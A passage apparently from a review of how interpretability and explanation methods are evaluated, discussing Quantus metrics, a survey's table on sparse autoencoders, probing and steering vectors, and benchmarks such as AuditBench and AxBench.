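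*Quantus* (Hedström, Weber and colleagues, 2022) introduces a software toolkit with more than 30 metrics in six categories, including faithfulness, robustness and complexity. Researchers use the toolkit to score explanation methods on their own models, so it isn't a finished table of results. It can also vary a metric's settings to show how much the ranking of methods depends on them. In one example, the ranking in a faithfulness test is influenced by what replaces the removed pixels. A table of metric scores should include this kind of check, because a ranking that changes with an arbitrary setting is a poor basis for choosing a method.

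The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* has a table with a row for each of four families of methods and a column for each of five qualities, such as completeness and stability. The methods are sparse autoencoders, circuit discovery (which looks for the parts of a network that produce a behaviour), probing and steering vectors. The entries are recommendations about what to measure. For example, the entry for the stability of sparse autoencoders is to train one several times and check whether the same features appear.

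Elsewhere, the survey defines two measures that would suit a task table: how much an explanation improves people's predictions of a model's behaviour, and how much it improves their chances of fixing an error. The table's column on human interpretability includes neither. Its entry for sparse autoencoders recommends checking whether different annotators describe a feature in the same way, but annotators could agree on a description that doesn't help anyone.

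Tables can also contain their authors' judgements. Kancharla compares three methods in a table with a column for practical usefulness, and describes Integrated Gradients there as "well suited for practical debugging". That conclusion comes from inspecting explanations of a film review classifier, and nobody used the explanations to debug anything.

AuditBench and AxBench come closer to the proposed layout. Their entries show how well each method performs a task, and they include a simple alternative such as ordinary chat or prompting. But AuditBench tests an AI agent, and AxBench has a language model judge the steered text. They could supply rows for AI users, but the rows for doctors, loan applicants and human auditors would still need studies with people.
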